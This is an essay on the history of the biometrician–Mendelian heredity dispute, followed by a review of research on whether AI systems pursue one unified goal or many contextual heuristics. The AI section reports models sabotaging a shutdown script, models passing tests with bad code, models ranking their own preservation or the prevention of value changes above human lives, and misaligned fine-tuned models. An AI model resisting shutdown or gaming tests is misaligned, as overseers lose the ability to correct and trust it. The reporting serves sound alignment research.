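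There is a good case that the dispute ended in reconciliation. Fisher took the biometricians' reliable measurements of resemblance as his data and explained them by segregation, the Mendelians' mechanism. Until then the biometricians had no mechanism, and the Mendelians had not worked out an account of height. People had also suggested much earlier that the two sides could be reconciled. In October 1902, five weeks before Yule's paper on the subject, Hugh Richardson wrote in *Nature* that Galton's and Mendel's ideas might both be true, like Boyle's and Charles's laws of gases.

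Plutynski (2004), in *Explanation in Classical Population Genetics*, describes Fisher's paper as a proof of possibility. Many biologists believed that Mendelian heredity was at odds with the biometricians' results and with gradual evolution. Fisher showed how all three could be true together, which nobody could be sure of without doing the mathematics. Punnett complained in 1916 that the paper dealt with weightless elephants on frictionless surfaces. His complaint is fair if Fisher was describing the actual inheritance of height, but it matters much less if Fisher was showing that two theories don't contradict each other, since an idealised population is enough for that.

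In a 2001 afterword that Plutynski quotes, Provine wrote that he had once seen the origins of population genetics as entirely good, but now thought that the models of the 1930s impeded the understanding of evolution. He had changed his mind about whether the models were still useful, which is a separate question from whether Fisher had shown the theories to be compatible.

Nordmann raises the more damaging objection that historians have been too quick to treat the opponents' belief that they disagreed as a mistake. He sees the dispute as a struggle among Darwinians over how to continue Darwin's work, because Bateson wrote in 1890 that he wanted "to pursue Darwin's problems and to employ Darwin's methods", and still believed in 1914 that natural selection acts on variation. In the usual story, Bateson was an anti-Darwinian facing the Darwinians Weldon and Pearson, and everyone confused Mendel's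 factors with evolution by jumps. On Nordmann's account, Bateson wanted to find out how variation arises, while the biometricians wanted to measure how selection acts on it. A theorem about correlations can't settle which question biologists should work on.

It is also too harsh to call the narrower argument about heredity "needless". In 1904 Pearson's Mendelian model gave a correlation of 1/3 where he had measured 0.46, and nobody had published a Mendelian model that did better. Provine's claim of a long delay is debatable too, because by 1918 geneticists had already worked out how Mendelian factors behave under random mating, how selection changes their frequencies, and how likely a new mutation is to spread.

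Fisher's paper also left much of the argument about evolution unresolved. Bateson had wondered whether the differences between species might lie in something other than Mendelian factors. Even in his 1930 book, Fisher took it for granted that species diverge by accumulating Mendelian mutations.

### Which theory explains the other

A synthesis combines two theories on equal terms, whereas a reduction derives the laws of one theory from another theory plus stated assumptions. The philosopher Sahotra Sarkar argues that Fisher reduced biometry to Mendelism, though not in a fully satisfactory way, and that the link between the two cannot reasonably be read as a synthesis.

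The 1918 paper fits the definition of reduction quite well, since Fisher derived the ancestral law's pattern of correlations from segregation. He also corrected the law, as often happens in a reduction. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, implies Galileo's rule that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate, but only approximately, because gravity weakens slightly with height. Fisher's formulas likewise replace Galton's fixed weights with ones that differ between traits.

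Nobody could have derived Mendelian inheritance from the correlations, because quite different mechanisms can produce the same correlations. Suppose that heredity blends. Each child's hereditary value is the average of its parents' values plus a new hereditary deviation, and the new deviations have half the variance of the population. Under random mating, averaging the parents halves the variance and the new deviations restore it. The resulting correlations compare as follows with those for Mendelian factors without dominance, assuming no environmental variation.

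| Relatives | Blending with constant new variation | Mendelian factors |
|---|---|---|
| Parent and child | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Siblings | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Grandparent and grandchild | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Uncle or aunt and nephew or niece | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Pearson could have measured a million families without being able to tell these two theories apart. He would have needed crosses or inbred lines.

Sarkar's qualification is easy to support. Fisher assumed that spouses resemble each other, which is a fact about marriage that doesn't come from Mendel's theory. According to Moran and Smith, his argument for linked factors was incomplete. He also had no independent evidence about dominance in the factors for height, and estimated it from the same correlations he was trying to explain.

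Fisher reduced the law of ancestral heredity to Mendel's theory. The main objection to calling this a reduction of biometry is that biometry was also a way of working, with correlation, regression and the normal curve as its tools. Fisher's derivation uses all three, and Bateson's methods could never have produced its conclusion from Mendelian premises.

Tabery also finds a reduction, but an earlier one in the opposite direction. He argues that Yule's 1902 paper, which most historians describe as the first synthesis, reduced Mendelism to biometry by making Mendel's laws a special case of the ancestral law. Yule could do this because he defined the ancestral law very loosely. As Shan quotes him, it meant only that knowing more about the ancestors' characters lets us calculate the average character of the offspring more exactly. Yule thought this would remain true even where dominance failed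 and Mendel's laws no longer held.

Tabery's reading helps to explain why neither side wanted the reconciliation Yule proposed. Bateson would have had to accept that a discovery he had compared to a gospel was a special case of his opponents' law. Yule's paper also attributed many of Bateson's conclusions to misreading Galton and Pearson. The biometricians had little to gain either, as Yule said with regret that he could not include the specific numerical laws Galton and Pearson had formulated.

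But Yule's argument is hard to call a strict reduction. Almost any hereditary trait would obey a law as loose as his, so nobody could derive a 3:1 ratio from it. His calculation began with Mendelian factors and ended with the influence of ancestry, as Fisher's did. Yule's mathematics already made Mendel's theory the more basic of the two, even if Tabery is right that Yule considered the ancestral law more general.

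### Units and masses

Darbishire, who had bred waltzing mice for Weldon, thought no derivation was necessary. He later described the 1904 meeting in a fable about two parties of wizards, the "life-measurers" and the "priest-followers". A young man called Petúrcha tells them that both may be right, which pleases neither party.

Darbishire set out the argument fully in papers of 1905 and 1906. He wrote that Mendel's theory is a physiological law describing how germ cells represent the characters of the organism they will produce, while the ancestral law is a statistical law about the proportions in which ancestors' characters reappear in a population. Shan quotes his shortest version, "Mendelism treated of units, and biometry of masses of units", by which Darbishire meant that each theory was true of its own subject.

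This has some merit. An insurance company can predict how many of its customers will die next year without knowing what will kill any of them, and a doctor's diagnosis doesn't contradict that forecast just because it concerns one patient. Pearson called for roughly this kind of science of heredity in 1896, when he temporarily gave up on formulas for individual parents and children.

However, facts about the units limit what can be true of the masses. The factors in Pearson's 1904 model could not produce correlations as high as those he had measured, and this mismatch remains even though a correlation describes a population. Somebody had to find the faulty assumption and redo the calculation. Shan cites the historian Rachel Ankeny, who notes that Darbishire offered no model that would reconcile the theories.

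The biometricians didn't always confine themselves to masses either. Weldon made a claim about units when he argued that ancestry affects what a particular pair of mice will produce, and Cuénot's crosses counted against it. Darbishire's division between the two kinds of law describes modern genetics well, but he assumed they were compatible, which Fisher had to demonstrate.

### Why Pearson rejected what Fisher accepted

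The philosopher Margaret Morrison thinks the contrast between biometricians and Mendelians has distracted attention from a more interesting one, between Pearson and Fisher. Both were skilled in biometric methods. In papers of 1904 and 1909, Pearson found the two theories partly compatible, but he still rejected Mendelism. Morrison traces the difference between Pearson and Fisher to the kinds of assumptions they made when modelling Mendelian populations.

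Pearson's and Fisher's models differ in how they treat the factors that affect a trait. Each factor has its own effect, degree of dominance and allele frequency, so a trait affected by 100 factors has 300 unknown quantities. In 1904 Pearson made the problem manageable by giving every factor the same values. Fisher let all 300 vary and showed that, under random mating, the genetic part of the resemblance between relatives depends on only two totals, the additive variance and the dominance variance. He could therefore ignore the individual values, which nobody could measure.

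Morrison's reorientation explains how two able statisticians could look at the same family data and reach opposite conclusions, but it explains less well why Pearson stuck to his. By 1909 more flexible models were available, including one of his own, yet he still doubted that segregation was universal. His distrust of unseen particles may have mattered more than any single assumption. The reorientation also gives Bateson and Weldon a minor place in a dispute that they did most to start.

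The historian Eileen Magnello denies that Pearson rejected Mendel's theory outright. She argues that by 1904 he had accepted Mendel's fundamental idea for characters that fall into distinct classes, and that in 1909 he proposed his own synthesis. She also defends Weldon, who found in 1902 that Mendel's results were too good to be true, before Fisher reached the same conclusion in 1936. Bateson took Weldon's finding as a rejection of Mendelism, and later writers gave Weldon no credit for it.

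Magnello corrects the caricature that either man thought Mendel's theory was worthless. But the two sides did disagree about how far the theory extended. Pearson accepted it for traits like coat colour, where the Mendelians' evidence was strongest, and rejected it for traits like height, where it was weakest. That was a reasonable position in 1904, but it still put him on the opposite side from Bateson on the question Fisher's paper addressed.

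### Class, eugenics and training

Donald MacKenzie and Barry Barnes, two sociologists of science, argued in 1975 that any explanation of the controversy had to include social factors. In *Sociobiologies in Competition* (1981), MacKenzie looks for such factors both within science and in how people used theories of heredity.

Eugenics is the obvious candidate for a cause of the dispute outside science. Pearson campaigned for it, and a theory of gradual, measurable change in whole populations suited reformers who wanted experts to plan society. Bateson was hostile to eugenics. Barnes linked Bateson's hostility to the interests of a traditional order based on land, the countryside and religious authority.

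Olby (1989), in *The Dimensions of Scientific Controversy*, is not convinced by this explanation. Bateson owned no land, was firmly agnostic, and disagreed with the old academic elite about degrees for women. Even if it works for Pearson and Bateson, Olby doubts that it can explain the quarrel between Weldon and Bateson, which started the dispute.

Supporters of eugenics also chose different theories of heredity. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* quotes a 1910 address by Montague Crackanthorpe, president of the Eugenics Education Society, who pleaded with both schools not to reject each other, since eugenics needed both. Charles Davenport, who founded *Biometrika* with Pearson and Weldon, became a leading American eugenicist and relied heavily on Mendel. Fisher was as committed to eugenics as Pearson was.

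The part of the argument about training is stronger. Bateson's skills were worth less if heredity was a matter for statistics, and Pearson's were worth less if breeders could work it out from a few well-chosen crosses. According to Olby, MacKenzie came to give these differences in skill more weight. They may well have affected what each side noticed. Weldon arranged peas on a scale of colours, while Bateson looked for two classes. But Weldon was a zoologist who supervised breeding experiments, so training does not separate the camps cleanly.

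In a 1980 paper answering MacKenzie and Barnes, the historian Nils Roll-Hansen treated the dispute as a test case for the sociology of scientific knowledge. He gave more weight to scientific evidence than they did, and later called Johannsen's work on beans the "crucial experiment".

Johannsen's beans do provide a test that family correlations could not. If inheritance blends and new variation arises constantly, selection should work even among the self-fertilised descendants of one plant, unless only crossing produces the new variation. In Mendel's theory, such plants have almost no heterozygous factors left to segregate, so selection should fail, as it did in Johannsen's lines.

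But a crucial experiment should change minds, and this one changed few in Britain. Johannsen tried in vain to persuade both sides that their approaches were compatible. The evidence from beans, wheat and maize can explain why most geneticists eventually agreed about segregation, but not why particular people held out for so long. Training, friendship and politics are still worth considering as reasons for their resistance.

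### Whether there were two camps

Shan thinks that most of these explanations start from a false division between biometricians and Mendelians. Historians usually class Yule, Darbishire and Weldon as biometricians, but Yule saw a mathematical way to make the two approaches compatible, Darbishire saw a philosophical one, and Weldon was working on a new theory. Johannsen and Tschermak influenced the debate from abroad without belonging to either school. Shan also quotes the historian Marga Vicedo, who found that most researchers in the United States had not taken a side.

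Shan disagrees with the many writers who have described the controversy in the terms of Thomas Kuhn, the philosopher who held that in a scientific revolution one shared framework, or paradigm, replaces another. Shan argues that neither side had a paradigm to defend. Bateson and his allies had no agreed list of Mendelian principles in the early 1900s. Shan dates the first statement of a biometric theory of inheritance to a 1903 paper by Pearson, which seems late given what Pearson had published on the ancestral law in 1898. If there was a first paradigm in the study of heredity, it was the classical genetics that Thomas Hunt Morgan's group in the United States established in the 1910s.

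Shan anticipates the objection that people can disagree and still belong to the same school. The chemists Joseph Priestley and Henry Cavendish, for example, had different theories of phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off, yet historians still call both of them phlogiston theorists. Shan answers that a school needs some core that all its members explicitly share, and that these schools had none.

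This standard seems too strict. Pearson and Weldon ran a journal together, resigned from a committee together and defended the same law. Darbishire's fable, which Shan quotes, describes two parties, each with a chief, so at least one man who was present and belonged to neither thought there were two camps. Shan is more convincing when he warns that we can infer little from the labels about what any one person believed. Yule accepted segregation as a possible mechanism and the ancestral law as a general description, and assigning him to a side does not help us understand his mathematics.

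### Whether Weldon could have won

From 1904 until his death, Weldon was writing a book called *Theory of Inheritance*. The unfinished manuscript is now in the library of University College London. In a passage that Shan quotes, Weldon says that the student of heredity should describe how the visible characters of relatives are connected, which would have been enough for Pearson, and also discover the process in germ cells and embryos that produces the connection.

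The manuscript combines the ancestral law with Galton's 1872 theory of hereditary elements and with then-recent work on cells, embryos and the regrowth of lost parts. According to a 1905 report in *The Lancet*, Weldon hoped for a theory in which "both views, the Galtonian and the Mendelian, will be reconciled". Pearson published a mathematical theory based on Weldon's notes in 1908.

Radick, in *Disputed Inheritance* (2023), argues that this work could have changed the course of biology. Weldon admired Mendel's experiments in a limited way, but thought that Bateson's version of them neglected what biologists were learning about how environments, both inside and outside the body, modify characters. Because Mendelian experiments made these influences look ignorable, Weldon thought the Mendelians were mistaking an exception for the rule. Radick also reports that by the winter of 1905–6 Bateson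 feared that Weldon was close to winning. On Radick's account, Weldon's death a few months later secured the Mendelian victory. In a review of the book, Endersby summarises the claim more bluntly, saying that Bateson out-talked Weldon and that this is why people talk about genes as straightforward determiners of traits.

Radick and his colleagues at Leeds tried to test this, as the University of Leeds explains in *Gregory Radick's "milestone" history of genetics shortlisted for Pickstone Prize*. They wrote and taught an introductory genetics course as it might have looked if Weldon had finished his book, with variability as the normal case and much more about context. Annie Jamieson and Radick reported in 2017 that these students believed less strongly in the power of genes by the end, while the beliefs of students on a conventional course did not change. The experiment suggests that the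 order in which teachers introduce ideas matters. But the course drew on a century of genetics that Weldon never had, so it can't show that his theory would have led researchers to the same discoveries.

Other critics think Mendelism won on its merits. Charlesworth (2025), in *Is Mendelism wrong?*, acknowledges the complications that Weldon emphasised, but stresses the experimental evidence for Mendel's rules. Elliott (2019), in *The Evolution of Biological Theories*, replies to an earlier version of Radick's case, arguing that later Mendelians could answer Weldon's objections and that Radick plays down their successes. Elliott considers the original theory not even approximately true by modern standards, but he thinks biologists had good reasons to prefer it and that it gave Darwin's theory the account of inheritance it lacked.

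The critics have the stronger argument about segregation. Cuénot in France, Nilsson-Ehle in Sweden and East in the United States would have counted the same ratios even if Weldon had lived longer, and any successful theory of heredity would have had to explain them. Radick's case is more plausible as a claim about emphasis. With more time, Weldon might well have persuaded teachers to start with traits like height, which thousands of genetic differences and the environment all affect, and to treat round and wrinkled peas as a special case.

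### Which claims survived

No single label fits the outcome, because the two sides disagreed about several things and neither was right about all of them. The Mendelians won the argument over what passes from parent to child, while the biometricians won the one over whether evolution can work with small differences. "Reduction" best describes what happened to the law of ancestral heredity, since Fisher derived it from Mendelian factors and corrected its numbers. "Reconciliation" suits the science that followed, in which geneticists use biometric methods to study Mendelian factors.

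| Claim | Who held it | Outcome | What geneticists now accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small differences of degree can be hereditary, and selection can act on them | Biometricians | Kept | Many factors of small effect supply much of the variation |
| Correlations between relatives measure the strength of heredity | Pearson | Changed | Shared environments and assortative mating also affect them |
| Ancestors' weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on | Galton, and Pearson with adjustments | Changed | The weights depend on the trait, its environment and how people choose mates |
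| Remote ancestors affect a child beyond what its parents carry | Weldon | Dropped | Ancestors' characters are evidence of the parents' alleles |
| A character depends on its context as well as on a single factor | Weldon | Kept | Other genes and the environment can alter a factor's effect |
| The two copies of a factor separate in the germ cells | Mendelians | Kept | Segregation is the normal rule, with rare exceptions |
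| The dominant character hides the other one in hybrids | Mendel, for the pea characters he chose | Changed | Dominance varies from complete to absent |
| Discontinuous variation is the kind that matters in heredity | Many early Mendelians | Dropped | Discrete factors can produce continuous traits |
| New species arise by jumps | Bateson and de Vries | Dropped as a general rule | Divergence is usually gradual, though some plants form new species at once by doubling their chromosomes |
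| Statistics is a misleading instrument for studying heredity | Bateson | Dropped | Researchers need statistics to find most of the factors for height |

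## Two accounts of AI motivation: a unified goal and many contextual heuristics

Researchers who study AI systems are in much the same position as Pearson with his family correlations. They can measure behaviour in great detail, but more than one mechanism could produce the same measurements.

The two accounts differ on what that mechanism is like. On the unified-goal account, the best explanation of an AI system's behaviour is one coherent set of ends that it pursues across contexts. On the contextual-heuristics account, the behaviour comes from many learned tendencies, each active in particular contexts. The difference matters for safety because a system with one harmful goal might plan around obstacles and pursue that goal in every setting, whereas a system made of many tendencies might be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. Good behaviour by the second kind of system in one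 setting would therefore be weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

### How training leaves the motive open

Most of the evidence concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, often many billions. In the first stage of training, a program feeds the network text, checks how well it predicts each next word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever produced a highly rated answer or a completed task.

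Nobody writes a motive into the network. The program scores only what the model does, so two networks that do the same thing get the same score. Suppose developers reward a model whenever its computer code passes a set of tests. The model might come to behave as if it aimed to write good code, or as if it aimed to pass tests. It might also have no general aim, just habits that work on tasks like these. The training record would be the same in each case until the model came across a way to pass the tests with bad code.

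The score used to train a model does not automatically become the model's goal either. Quintin Pope, a computer scientist, made this point in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP. Developers trained GPT-4 to reduce its errors in predicting text, but Pope thinks that, to the extent GPT-4 has goals, reducing those errors is not one of them.

Behaviour after training can be just as ambiguous. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave models a series of problems and told them to allow a shutdown. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script and carried on working, which looked like self-preservation. When other researchers added to the instructions that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, most of the resistance disappeared. Either a drive to survive or a conflict between the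 two instructions could explain the first result, but the conflict explains the second much better.

### The case for a unified goal

One argument for the unified-goal account is that incoherent preferences are costly. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a little each time it swaps an item for one it prefers. A trader could repeatedly take it through all three swaps, leaving it with the item it started with and less money. An agent whose preferences contain no such cycles can rank all the outcomes, and economists represent the ranking with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. If the agent also treats risks consistently, the utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of its possible outcomes' utilities.

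Training that penalises waste should therefore make a system behave more as if it had a utility function. But this applies only where incoherence leads to a penalty during training, and a chatbot is rarely offered trades that exploit cycles in its preferences.

Long tasks may put more pressure on models to be coherent, because a model that works on software for days has to pursue one goal through many steps and setbacks. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues expect coherence to grow partly for this reason (*Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, 2026). They add that developers now train models directly to behave the same way when irrelevant details of a request change, but they acknowledge that models' personas drift during long conversations.

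Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utility functions in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and had each model choose between two at a time. They presented each pair in both orders because order can affect the choice. In studies like this, a model "prefers" whichever outcome it chooses more often.

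The researchers gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, to allow for inconsistent choices. The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ is the proportion of a normal curve that lies below the value in brackets. If x has an average utility one unit higher than y's and both have a spread of one unit, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the closer the model is to having a single ranking.

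The predictions became more accurate as models grew. The largest models had cyclic preferences in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes, compared with 25% for random choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, weighted by probability.

Mazeika and colleagues looked for signs of planning by writing 20 scenarios in which a starting situation leads to one of two endings with some probability. An agent that plans should value a starting situation for the endings it makes likely. Larger models' choices fitted this pattern better, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

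Some of the utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States. Larger models also tended to give lower utilities to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed, as one would expect from an agent with goals to protect. Mazeika and colleagues did not find that models resist such changes.

These results are the best evidence for the unified-goal account, but defenders of contextual heuristics point out that the study forced a choice even where a model might have had no preference. Graham and colleagues cite a later experiment in which GPT-4o, given a neutral option in similar comparisons, chose it every time. They also cite a 2026 study by Zhou and Ackerman, who found that models' stated preferences do not predict their behavior on real tasks.

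One of Mazeika and colleagues' own findings also fits poorly with a stable set of goals. GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's often do. An agent that applies such a curve afresh each day will change its mind as time passes. Suppose it divides a payment's value by 1 + 0.1t, where t is the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in six months, because the later payment is worth only $937.50 to it. If both payments are delayed by another year, it prefers the $1,500. So it would plan to wait for the larger sum, then take the smaller one when the time came.

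### The case for contextual heuristics

In 2022, Pope and Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, set out a version of the contextual-heuristics account called shard theory. The *shard theory* page on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, defines shards as computations that activate in particular contexts and steer behaviour, in both brains and artificial networks. When a shard leads to reward, learning strengthens the circuits responsible, so the shard is more likely to activate again in similar circumstances.

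Shard theory began as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates a person's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. Over time the person acquires a "friendship shard" that affects decisions when friends are around. When several shards are active at once, they settle on a plan through a process that shard theorists compare to bidding.

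A small network trained to find cheese in mazes illustrates how this might work in an AI system. During training the cheese was always near the top right corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" both led to success. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout. A proponent of the unified-goal account would ask which goal the network had really learned. A shard theorist would say that it had learned both, and would try to predict which one a given maze would bring out.

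There is also a counting argument for expecting preferences to vary with context. Three outcomes can be ranked in six ways. If an agent can rank them differently in each of ten contexts, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible combinations, and only six of them keep the same ranking throughout. Training starts from a random network, so the network is unlikely to start with one fixed ranking.

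But training does not pick the final network at random. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM (2026) quotes a good reply to a similar argument: almost no imaginable systems produce grammatical English, yet language models do. Developers work hard to make models complete long tasks reliably, so they may well produce a system that is just as improbable.

A more serious problem is that shard theory can be hard to test. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, though sympathetic to the theory, says that it does not yet make enough concrete, formal predictions about trained systems. A shard theorist can suppose another shard whenever a model does something unexpected, much as Castle's critics could suppose another modifier. The unified-goal account has the same weakness, because a complicated enough goal can fit any behaviour. The accounts make different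 predictions only if the goal has to be fairly simple and stable, and the shards have to respond to contexts researchers can identify in advance.

### Preferences under graded changes

If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this with statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list. They used a language model to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each statement, making a seven-step ladder. After checking the ladders with people and a second model, they kept 100.

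They compared every step with 30 other statements, 20 times each. This gave 3,000 curves for each model. Each curve showed how often the model chose the ladder's statement as that statement improved. A curve passed if it never dipped, so it would fail if the model chose the fourth step 50% of the time but the fifth only 48%.

The share of curves that passed averaged 59.5% across 16 model set-ups and ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%. When Ajayi and colleagues asked the models to choose between two steps of the same ladder, the models chose the higher one about 97% of the time, so they could tell which step was better. The inconsistency appeared when the models compared the steps with something else.

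Larger models also did not do consistently better. Among three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the middle one did best, and all three improved when allowed to reason before answering.

| Model | Curves that passed without reasoning | Curves that passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

This counts against the claim that models become more coherent as they get larger, although developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

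A defender of the unified-goal account can reply that the test is very strict. Each curve has six steps, and if dips were independent, an 8% chance of a dip at each step would lower the pass rate to about 60%. A statistical test found a reliable upward trend in 77% of the curves, and a statement's position on its ladder helped predict choices that the researchers had held back.

The test can also be too lenient, because a flat curve passes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80.1% with reasoning, but its curves were notably flat and only 58% of them had a reliable trend. It may therefore have passed in some cases by making the same choice however much the statement improved.

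With reasoning on, 89% of curves about life and species passed, but only 39% of those about personal freedom did. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. Random noise would not obviously produce such a gap, so on balance the study favours the contextual-heuristics account, though less strongly than the average pass rate implies.

### Preferences in different tasks

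Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their results held when they translated the questions, reworded them or put irrelevant text before them, but not whether a model's preferences changed with its task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, using five models and more than 1.2 million choices. They gave each model the same choices as bare questions and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog.

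In their first experiment, they asked which of two countries was better in some respect, such as having "better vibes" or being more democratic. For Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, they also measured the effects of rewording the question and changing the temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

| What changed | Comparisons with a significant shift in preferences |
|---|---|
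| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |
| Wording | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Task | 22 of 60 (37%) |

The 5% for temperature is about what chance would give. The task had a much larger effect. Compared with their average rankings, all five models ranked countries in the Global South higher when writing a video blog and countries in the Global North higher when answering the bare question. The bare question is therefore one context among many, and Mazeika and colleagues' utilities may describe only how models behave in that context.

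The second experiment repeated the utility measurements with 50 outcomes. The overall ranking hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but on average 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. World events such as nuclear war changed rank least, while animal welfare, human life and the model's own preservation changed more. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one human death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when the task was a video blog, and for none in the other three tasks.

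The exchange rates between outcomes also varied. For the median pair, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, though a typical difference between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. The ratios become unstable when an outcome's utility is close to zero, which probably explains some of the most extreme shifts. Even so, the value of a human life in money, where this problem should be smaller, varied by a factor of 1.89.

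This is the strongest evidence for the contextual-heuristics account, because the variation follows the context instead of being random. The unified-goal side has two good replies. First, the correlation of 0.96 means the models are consistent about most large differences. Second, a writer with stable values may still write different things for Reddit and for a teacher. A model with the single goal of giving users what they expect would do the same. Trhlik and colleagues say their experiments can't separate a change in preferences from a change in what the model infers about the user.

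The first reply would be more convincing if more capable models were less sensitive to context. But of the five models, the most capable, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was the most sensitive, and the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, was the least. This is only weak evidence about the effect of capability, because there were just five models and they came from different developers.

### Systematic and random errors

Errors offer another way to test for a unified goal. A system with the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction each time, while a system without a stable goal may go wrong unpredictably. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the two kinds of error separately, using a standard formula:

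error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance again measures the scatter around the average. If the right answer is 10 and a model always answers 12, the squared bias is 4 and the variance is 0. If it answers 6, 8, 12 and 14, the bias is 0 and the variance is 10. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.

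The researchers generally asked a model each question at least 30 times, using science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The random share of the error was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer. Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but more of their error was random.

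In the Qwen3 family, larger models had a smaller share of error that was random on easy questions, but on the hardest questions that share stayed level or rose with size, with considerable noise. Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

RobertM criticised the measure because it depends only on the proportions of the two kinds of error, so a model that hardly ever errs could count as highly incoherent, and a rock would count as perfectly coherent. One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. The paper now calls the measure "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein, another of the researchers, still expects measured trends to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought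 experiments do.

Graham and colleagues found a more specific problem in the multiple-choice results. When a model's most common answer is right, the formula counts nearly all of its error as random. A model that answers correctly 8 times out of 9 gets a random share of 1, the maximum, while one that gives the same wrong answer 8 times out of 9 gets 0.125. A model can therefore look less coherent because it has become more accurate, as in this made-up example with 100 questions.

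| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it always gets wrong in the same way | 40 | 5 |
| Questions it usually gets right | 60 | 95 |
| Chance of an error on those | 20% | 10% |
| Random errors per 100 answers | 12 | 9.5 |
| All errors per 100 answers | 52 | 14.5 |
| Random share | 23% | 66% |

The stronger model strays from its usual answer less often, but its random share is almost three times as high. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original data for three families of models using four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in every family.

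The finding about longer reasoning is less vulnerable to this criticism, but it has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more answers look plausible than a short one can. The scatter would then come from the question and reveal little about the model.

Even without these problems, the results would not clearly favour contextual heuristics. That account predicts that behaviour will change with context, but Hägele and colleagues mostly measured how much answers varied when the question stayed the same. Random variation is evidence against a system that pursues one goal flawlessly, but it doesn't show that the system has a set of organised tendencies instead. Systematic errors are equally hard to interpret, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a physics question probably lacks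 knowledge and may not have a wrong goal.

### Contradictions between answers

Graham and colleagues designed their own test to avoid mistaking ambiguity or indifference for incoherence. They wrote 175 short questions that either had high stakes or had a clearly desirable answer, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. Each model answered every question 20 times in its own words. A language model judge then sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at the same time.

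They converted the result into an effective number of positions, which is 1 if all 20 answers are compatible and 2 if they split evenly between two incompatible positions. The 16 ordinary models, which included Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, averaged about 1.06. Depending on the model, 71% to 94% of questions produced just one position.

Models given extra training on a narrow set of examples did much worse. Researchers create such models to study misalignment, because training on insecure code, for example, can lead to harmful answers on unrelated subjects. One interpretation is that the model has adopted a malicious character with goals of its own. But when Graham and colleagues asked the insecure-code model to describe itself, its 20 answers split into five incompatible identities, and its effective number of positions was about 2.4. The model it came from gave the same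 identity every time. Another model, whose training examples matched Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" to "Who am I?" as to "Who are you?"

Narrow training therefore seems to have given these models many separate associations rather than a new unified goal, which favours the contextual-heuristics account. Defenders of the unified-goal account can answer that the training simply damaged the models. The insecure-code model's score on a school mathematics test fell from 94% to 78%, though several other inconsistent models lost no ability. Two models trained on politically slanted economics answers became as consistent as ordinary ones when the researchers mixed in an equal amount of harmless data, so coherence may come from breadth of training.

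The ordinary models' consistency is more favorable to the unified-goal account, but a collection of contextual habits could also give the same answer whenever it met the same question. Graham and colleagues partly addressed this by asking each of 20 further questions in three ways, for instance with the offer of a tip or with a threat. Every ordinary model kept the same position across all three versions of at least 17 questions. Most of these questions were factual, though, such as whether goldfish have three-second memories. Trhlik and colleagues found the largest shifts on questions that no fact settles, so the two studies are compatible. Graham and colleagues also say that a good result on their test does not establish that a model is coherent.

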